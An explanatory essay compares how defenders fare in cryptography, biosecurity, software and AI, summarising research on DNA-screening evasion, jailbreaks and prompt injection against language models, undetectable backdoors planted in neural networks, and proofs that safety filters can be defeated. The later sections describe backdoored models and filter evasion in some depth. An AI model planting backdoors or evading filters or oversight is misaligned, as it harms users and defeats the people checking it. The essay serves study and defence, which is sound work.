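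Automation could make laboratory work less of an obstacle. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still had to build the laboratory, restock it and deal with some equipment failures, and that its creators did not test whether beginners could do dangerous work there. Defenders would benefit from such laboratories too. But faster laboratory work would shorten only part of their timeline because, unlike attackers, they also have to show that a vaccine is safe in thousands of people.

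For now, much depends on whether AI companies can keep their models from helping attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company had disrupted since December 2025, so some people have tried to misuse its models this way. Safeguards can also fail through oversight. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialized biology tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

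### Checking DNA orders

Laboratories commonly buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, so they can stop a suspicious order before shipping it.

In 2025, researchers at Microsoft revealed a weakness in this software. Working only in simulation, they used freely available AI tools to produce thousands of versions of a toxin, changing its sequence while trying to preserve its structure. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that most of these versions might have evaded screening. The researchers worked discreetly with others in the field for ten months on a fix, which went to DNA suppliers around the world.

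*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that the updates to the screening software greatly improved detection of the variants more likely to work. The trade publication GlobalSpec puts the detection rate for the most dangerous sequences at 97% after the update. Nobody knows how the proteins in the missed 3% would behave in reality.

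Defenders did well here. They found the gap themselves, and only the suppliers had to install the update. Tens of millions of customers did not have to update anything, as users of a vulnerable phone would. But screening works best on sequences that resemble known threats. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which newly created proteins might be dangerous is a significant future challenge. Microsoft also expects new weaknesses to keep appearing. The contest is therefore more like antivirus software against new computer viruses than a cipher against a codebreaker.

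### Defenses that work against many diseases

Unlike vaccines, air-cleaning equipment and respirators don't have to match a particular pathogen. Defenders can install or stockpile them years before an attack, and those already in use also reduce ordinary infections, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. Bengio and colleagues think that less indoor transmission, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and safer laboratories would each probably lower biological risks, whether or not AI is involved.

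Some of the evidence that ventilation reduces infections comes from schools. In the Italian region of Marche, researchers compared COVID-19 infections in more than 10,000 classrooms, about 300 of which had mechanical ventilation. Students in the ventilated rooms were at least 70% less likely to be infected in class. Schools with ventilation may have differed in other ways, so ventilation may not explain the whole difference.

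Ultraviolet light can disinfect air without replacing it. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a ward with tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. Among animals that breathed untreated air, 35% became infected, compared with 9.5% of those that received air only while ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling were on. Results in everyday buildings are less impressive, and disinfecting one room's air can't prevent infections that people catch in other rooms. A trial in four Australian care homes found at most a modest reduction in respiratory infections, and its main comparison was not statistically significant.

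Respirators protect their wearers more directly. US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted half-mask respirator reduces the airborne particles a person breathes in to a tenth. Getting people to wear one is difficult. In a trial across 600 Bangladeshi villages, a campaign for simpler masks raised their use from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. That 9% measures the effect of the campaign rather than of wearing a mask, since most people still went without one. More people would probably wear one in a much deadlier outbreak.

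Early warning gives all the other measures more time. In 2022, British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there had developed paralysis, and offered booster vaccines to children. They were looking for a known virus. Detecting an unknown one requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and searching for anything spreading unusually fast. AI can help with the search, but people still have to collect samples and pay for sequencing.

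The costs look small beside those of a pandemic. A portable air filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars. A billion reusable respirators at $40 each would cost $40 billion. In early 2022, the International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, about 350 times as much. These are only purchase prices, though. Someone also has to store the respirators, replace their filters and get them to people within days.

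The defenders' strongest argument is that broad defenses let them do their slow work before an attack, as attackers do. Defenders may not know that anyone is planning an attack, and most of the slow work on a vaccine matched to the pathogen comes after the attack, while people are dying.

### Whether any of this resembles a longer key

A longer key multiplies the attacker's work far more than the defender's. Clean air comes closest to that in biology, because epidemics grow exponentially.

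Let R be the average number of people each infected person infects. Suppose R is 3, and 90% of infections happen in rooms where defenders can clean the air. Suppose also that doubling the supply of clean air halves the risk in those rooms. Starting from one case, and ignoring immunity, the tenth round of infection looks like this:

| Supply of clean air | R | Expected new infections in the tenth round |
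|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 3 | 59,000 |
| Twice as much | 1.65 | 150 |
| Four times as much | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Eight times as much | 0.64 | 0.01 |

Quadrupling the clean air supply reduces infections in the tenth round of transmission by a factor of about 76,000. Once R, the average number of people each case infects, is below 1, each round is smaller than the last on average, and the outbreak dies out. A moderate, predictable expense can therefore prevent a great deal of harm.

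But clean air reduces the damage from an attack without adding to the work of preparing one. It might discourage attackers who want to cause a pandemic. Cryptographers can calculate how much work each extra bit of a key adds for an attacker, but nobody can do the same for each extra air filter.

Cleaning indoor air also can't prevent infections that happen elsewhere. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases, has an R of about 15 where nobody is immune. If 10% of infections happened outside the protected rooms, even perfectly clean air inside them could not bring R below 1.5. Doubling the clean air also takes roughly twice as much equipment and power in every building, whereas using a longer cryptographic key takes only slightly more computation.

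The cost of detecting a pathogen earlier grows exponentially with the number of days of warning defenders gain. To detect it when a tenth as many people have it, they have to sequence roughly ten times as much material. If infections double every five days, this gives them about 17 more days of warning, and another 17 days would require ten times as much sequencing again. The first increases may still be worth paying for, because a response that starts 17 days earlier faces only a tenth as many infections.

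Supplying respirators to a second billion people costs about as much as supplying the first billion. Screening adds little to the price of a DNA order, but it does not rely on a problem assumed to be computationally hard, and doubling the computation a supplier uses for screening does not double the computation an attacker needs to evade it.

Defenders can still gain a lot by combining measures. If R is 3 and two independent measures each halve transmission everywhere, R falls to 0.75, though neither alone would have stopped the outbreak. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defense. The analysis suggests that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a government program, which other governments would have to deter. Clean air and respirators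 would help against both, and against natural or accidental outbreaks.

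## Which features of a field give defenders the advantage

Defenders against disease can combine measures until an outbreak dies out, but they have nothing as cheap and strong as a longer key. Six features explain most of the difference between cryptography and biology:

1. The defender designs the system.
2. People can state exactly what it means for the system to be safe.
3. Anyone can check a claim of safety cheaply.
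4. The attacker has to act through a defined interface.
5. The defender can hold a secret random key.
6. Defenders can copy a fix at almost no cost.

Different defenses rely on different features. A cipher needs a secret key. A proof about a program needs an exact statement and a check that takes little compute. It needs no secret, so the program's owner can publish everything. A sandbox needs a defined interface, and patching needs copies that are easy to make.

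These features make a large advantage possible but don't guarantee one. SIKE had all six and was still broken, because the mathematical problem behind it was easier than anyone had thought.

| Feature | Cryptography | Ordinary software | Human body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender designs the system | Yes | Yes, but much of it is old | No |
| Exact statement of safety | Yes | For some properties | No |
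| Cheap check | For proofs, not for hardness | Only where there is a proof | No |
| Defined interface | In the mathematics | Partly | Barely |
| Secret random key | Yes | Short ones, such as memory tags | Something similar |
| Cheap copying of fixes | Yes, but slow to install | Yes, but slow to install | Designs only |

### The disputed entries

Cryptographers can check a security reduction line by line, but they can't check the hardness assumption it depends on. Years of failed attacks partly make up for this. Thousands of products rely on the same few hard problems, so experts can concentrate their attacks on those problems, and each year without a break is evidence for the security of all those products. Nobody can test a hospital's network this way, because no other hospital has quite the same one.

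The interface is also less secure in practice than in theory. A mathematical definition of security lists what an attacker can do, such as read encrypted messages. These lists did not include recording keystrokes, as the FBI did, or exploiting the timing leak in KyberSlash. Still, a remote attacker can reach ordinary software only by sending it data, and designers can make the software reject data in the wrong format.

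The body has entry points too, but defenders can't close them at will. Most strains of HIV need a receptor called CCR5 to enter a cell, and people who inherit two broken copies of its gene largely resist those strains. But receptors have normal functions in the cell, and nobody can alter eight billion people to remove the ones that viruses exploit.

The secret key is the hardest entry to settle, because the immune system does use randomness. Certain white blood cells build their receptors by shuffling pieces of genes, so each person has a huge, unpredictable collection of receptors. When a receptor happens to fit an invader, the cells carrying it multiply, and some survive for years as a memory of the infection.

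However, in an infection the defender has to do the searching, whereas in codebreaking the attacker has to search for the defender's key. The body usually takes a week or more to find a receptor that fits the pathogen, which multiplies in the meantime. The pathogen only has to spread before the body finds a match, or change its surface afterwards, as influenza does. The immune system's use of randomness is therefore more like a fuzzer's, which is to search, than a cipher's, which is to make a key hard to guess.

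A vaccine can add to immune memory, but doctors can't lengthen the "key" or replace it after an attack. Some viruses also damage the immune system. Measles destroys many memory cells, and HIV infects cells that coordinate the immune response.

Vaccine makers can copy a design at almost no cost, but they still have to manufacture each dose. A factory controller that can't stop for updates is in some ways more like the body than like a phone, because a patch for it is easy to copy but hard to install.

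### Neural networks, software without a specification

Neural networks are software, so their developers can copy a fix to every machine they run. But training produces a network's behavior by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well on examples. Nobody wrote the resulting rules line by line, and engineers mostly can't read them.

Image classifiers are the simplest case. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a network err, such as a picture of a cat, changed too slightly for a person to notice, that a classifier labels a truck. Researchers can state a safety property exactly here, for example that changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range (about 3%) should never change the answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call even this "toy" problem largely unsolved after a decade of work.

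*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for an image classifier with a recent defense. On a standard set of small photos in ten categories, the classifier was right about 86% of the time on ordinary photos and about half the time under strong attacks. With 100 categories, it was right 61% of the time on ordinary photos and less than a quarter of the time under the strongest attacks.

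Some methods do better. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many such defenses, said that accuracy under attack is usually 50 to 70%. He pointed out that even at 70%, an attacker can try four times and will probably succeed once. (If the attempts are independent, the chance is 76%.)

Published defenses have also tended not to last. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three studies in which researchers broke ten of ten detection methods, seven of nine defenses accepted at a leading conference, and 13 of 13 later defenses. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacks, has held up best. But it works less well for large networks, and training against one kind of attack doesn't protect against others. Some methods are proven to work, but typically only against changes even smaller than those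 people fail to notice.

For language models, the problem doesn't even have an exact statement. Developers want to prevent harmful answers, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge, and attackers may be able to fool the judge. There is also no equivalent of the 3% limit, because a prompt can be any text. Rando and colleagues argue that even a rule that applies in every context, such as never explaining how to build a bomb, is hard to define or test, because the same knowledge can take so many forms.

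In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against either jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its developer's rules, or prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the model reads. Most of the papers introducing these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Two defenses that had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through over 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers used plenty of computing power, but they argue that a defense that can be broken with a few days of computing on graphics processors is not comparable to a cipher.

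Developers have since made their models much harder to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models, so that it could fix their weaknesses before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that after training with GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a test of direct prompt injection one sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

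By October, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, which reach the model through outside material such as web pages (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If each indirect attempt has a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At the direct rate of 0.01%, the chance would be 1%. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, still records successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

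The research organization FAR.AI measures something closer to a work factor, the cost in dollars of finding a jailbreak that reliably gets a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts this cost at $14,000 or more for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the testers couldn't break. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break, and Grok cost only $24 in its weakest area. Developers can therefore add a lot to an attacker's costs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, but adds that attackers can still get around the safeguards.

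But AI developers can't restore their advantage by lengthening a key, as cryptographers can. If better tools made the search for jailbreaks 100 times cheaper, a $14,000 search would cost $140, and developers would need new research and training to restore the old margin. Attackers can also share a working jailbreak for free until the developer blocks it. Developers of the weaker models could still improve easily by adopting FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard, which consists entirely of defenses that other developers already use.

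### Taking decisions out of people's hands

An employee who approves payments has almost none of the six features. Nobody can write a specification for good judgment, or fix a weakness in every employee the way a patch fixes a flaw in every copy of a program. In 2024 a worker in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals who had used AI to impersonate senior colleagues on a video call.

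Training people to be more suspicious has limited effect, but defenders can use cryptography to make some decisions for them. A hardware security key is a small device that logs its owner in by signing a message from a website. The browser includes the site's actual address in what the device signs, so a signature obtained by a fake bank site won't work on the real one, even if the owner is completely fooled. In 2018 Google said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring these keys early in 2017.

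Companies can similarly protect payments by refusing any transfer that lacks digital signatures from two people, even if the caller sounds familiar. A computer can check a signature exactly, but people are bad at noticing when someone is impersonating a colleague.

A signature doesn't show that the signer understood what they were signing. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, where several people had to approve each large transfer with hardware devices. The hackers had altered the web page used to review transfers, so the signers approved a different transfer from the one on their screens. Attackers can also persuade a help desk to replace a key they claim to have lost.

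A signature also doesn't show that a message is true. A dishonest politician can sign a false promise, so signatures alone won't give voters the advantage that Irving hopes for.

### When hard problems protect the attacker

Computational hardness protects whoever holds the secret, including criminals. Ransomware gangs encrypt their victims' files with the same ciphers that protect bank transfers. Victims can't break those ciphers, so without backups they usually need the gang's key to recover their files.

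Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a secret can also protect an attacker who tampers with a neural network. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a network that decides on loans. A dishonest company can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get the decision they want by altering any application very slightly. They proved two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

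One result applies to any classifier but assumes the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. People who see altered applications can't produce new ones without the key.

The other result holds even if the bank can inspect the weights and all the training data. It covers only two fairly simple training methods, neither of which produces today's large language models. It also assumes that the trainer controls the random numbers used in training. For one method it further assumes that lattice problems are hard to solve, and for the other that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network.

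Defenders can't hope that these assumptions are false, because their own cryptography depends on similar ones. Secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do, so disproving the assumption behind the first result would also break nearly all cryptography.

The backdoors also limit what testing can achieve. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor while appearing to use that method, every input to the backdoored classifier has an adversarial example, but no efficient test can distinguish that classifier from an honestly trained one.

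Attackers gain much less when they have less control over the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples, as in most published backdoor attacks on language models. Suppose 500 labeled examples are enough to teach the model a hidden rule. A defender with 500 such examples and full access to the model can repeat the training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this result.

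The defender still needs representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and such inputs may be very rare. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who control the randomness of training or edit the weights directly, so it doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues.

Hardness can also defeat filters, the smaller programs that screen what enters and leaves a language model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a set amount of computation, even with many machines working at once. Under that assumption, there are models for which any input filter much faster than the model fails to distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

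In course notes from MIT (2026), "much faster" means that if the model takes t steps, the filter takes at most t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is one half, the filter for a model that takes a trillion steps can take at most a million. If the model secretly cooperates with the user, Ball and colleagues need to assume only that one-way functions exist, and the result also covers filters that use more computation than the model.

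They also proved that filtering outputs can fail, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This result requires a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access, a condition that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also highlights. The harm might appear only after someone acts on the answer, for example by following a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

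The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorems, which show only that some models defeat every filter that uses little compute. Ball and colleagues accept that the behavior of the model in their proof may seem contrived. But they argue that a regulator who can't see inside a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains, and that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks.

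The theorem about inputs no longer applies if a defender gives the filter as much computation as the model. That could double the computation needed for every answer, whereas a longer key adds only slightly to the computation needed for encryption. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) recommend that government auditors have access to a model's weights. This would help against many problems, but the earlier result on backdoors shows that auditors cannot always tell from the weights what a model will do.

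### Whether defenders can build the missing features

Software didn't always have the features that now protect it. SQL injection was among the worst problems on the web until developers adopted queries that keep commands apart from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains why the same fix doesn't work for language models. A model predicts the next piece of text from everything it has read so far, whether that came from its user or from a stranger's email. He thinks developers may never fix prompt injection as completely as they fixed SQL injection.

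He recommends using ordinary code to limit what the model can do, so that while it reads a stranger's email it has no more power than the stranger. This gives developers a defined interface for the model's actions, though not for its text, and the limit holds even if the stranger gains full control of the model through the email. But an assistant under this rule can't read a customer's email and then update the customer's account by itself, which may be what its owner wanted it to do.

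A bank worried about backdoors could supply its own random numbers for training and require a proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This approach also works only if the bank needs the trainer's computers and not its expertise. Further training by the bank may not help, because the backdoors based on signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to inputs can disrupt a backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

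In biology, defenders can redesign the body's surroundings more easily than the body. DNA suppliers that screen orders are an interface that people must go through unless they can make DNA themselves. Biologists have also rewritten the genetic code of the bacterium *E. coli* so that the cell misreads the genes of many viruses and they can't reproduce in it, though some viruses could still infect an early version. The new code resembles a secret key, except that anyone can read it by sequencing the cell. Nobody knows how to make such a change throughout a living person.

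An exact definition of safety may be the hardest feature to get. More capable AI can find proofs and design vaccines, but a better prover can't settle disagreements about which chatbot answers are harmful. Defenders have made most progress by choosing a narrower property that they can state exactly, such as that a program never misuses memory or that no large payment leaves without two signatures. They then have to judge how much of the harm they care about could still happen when that property holds.
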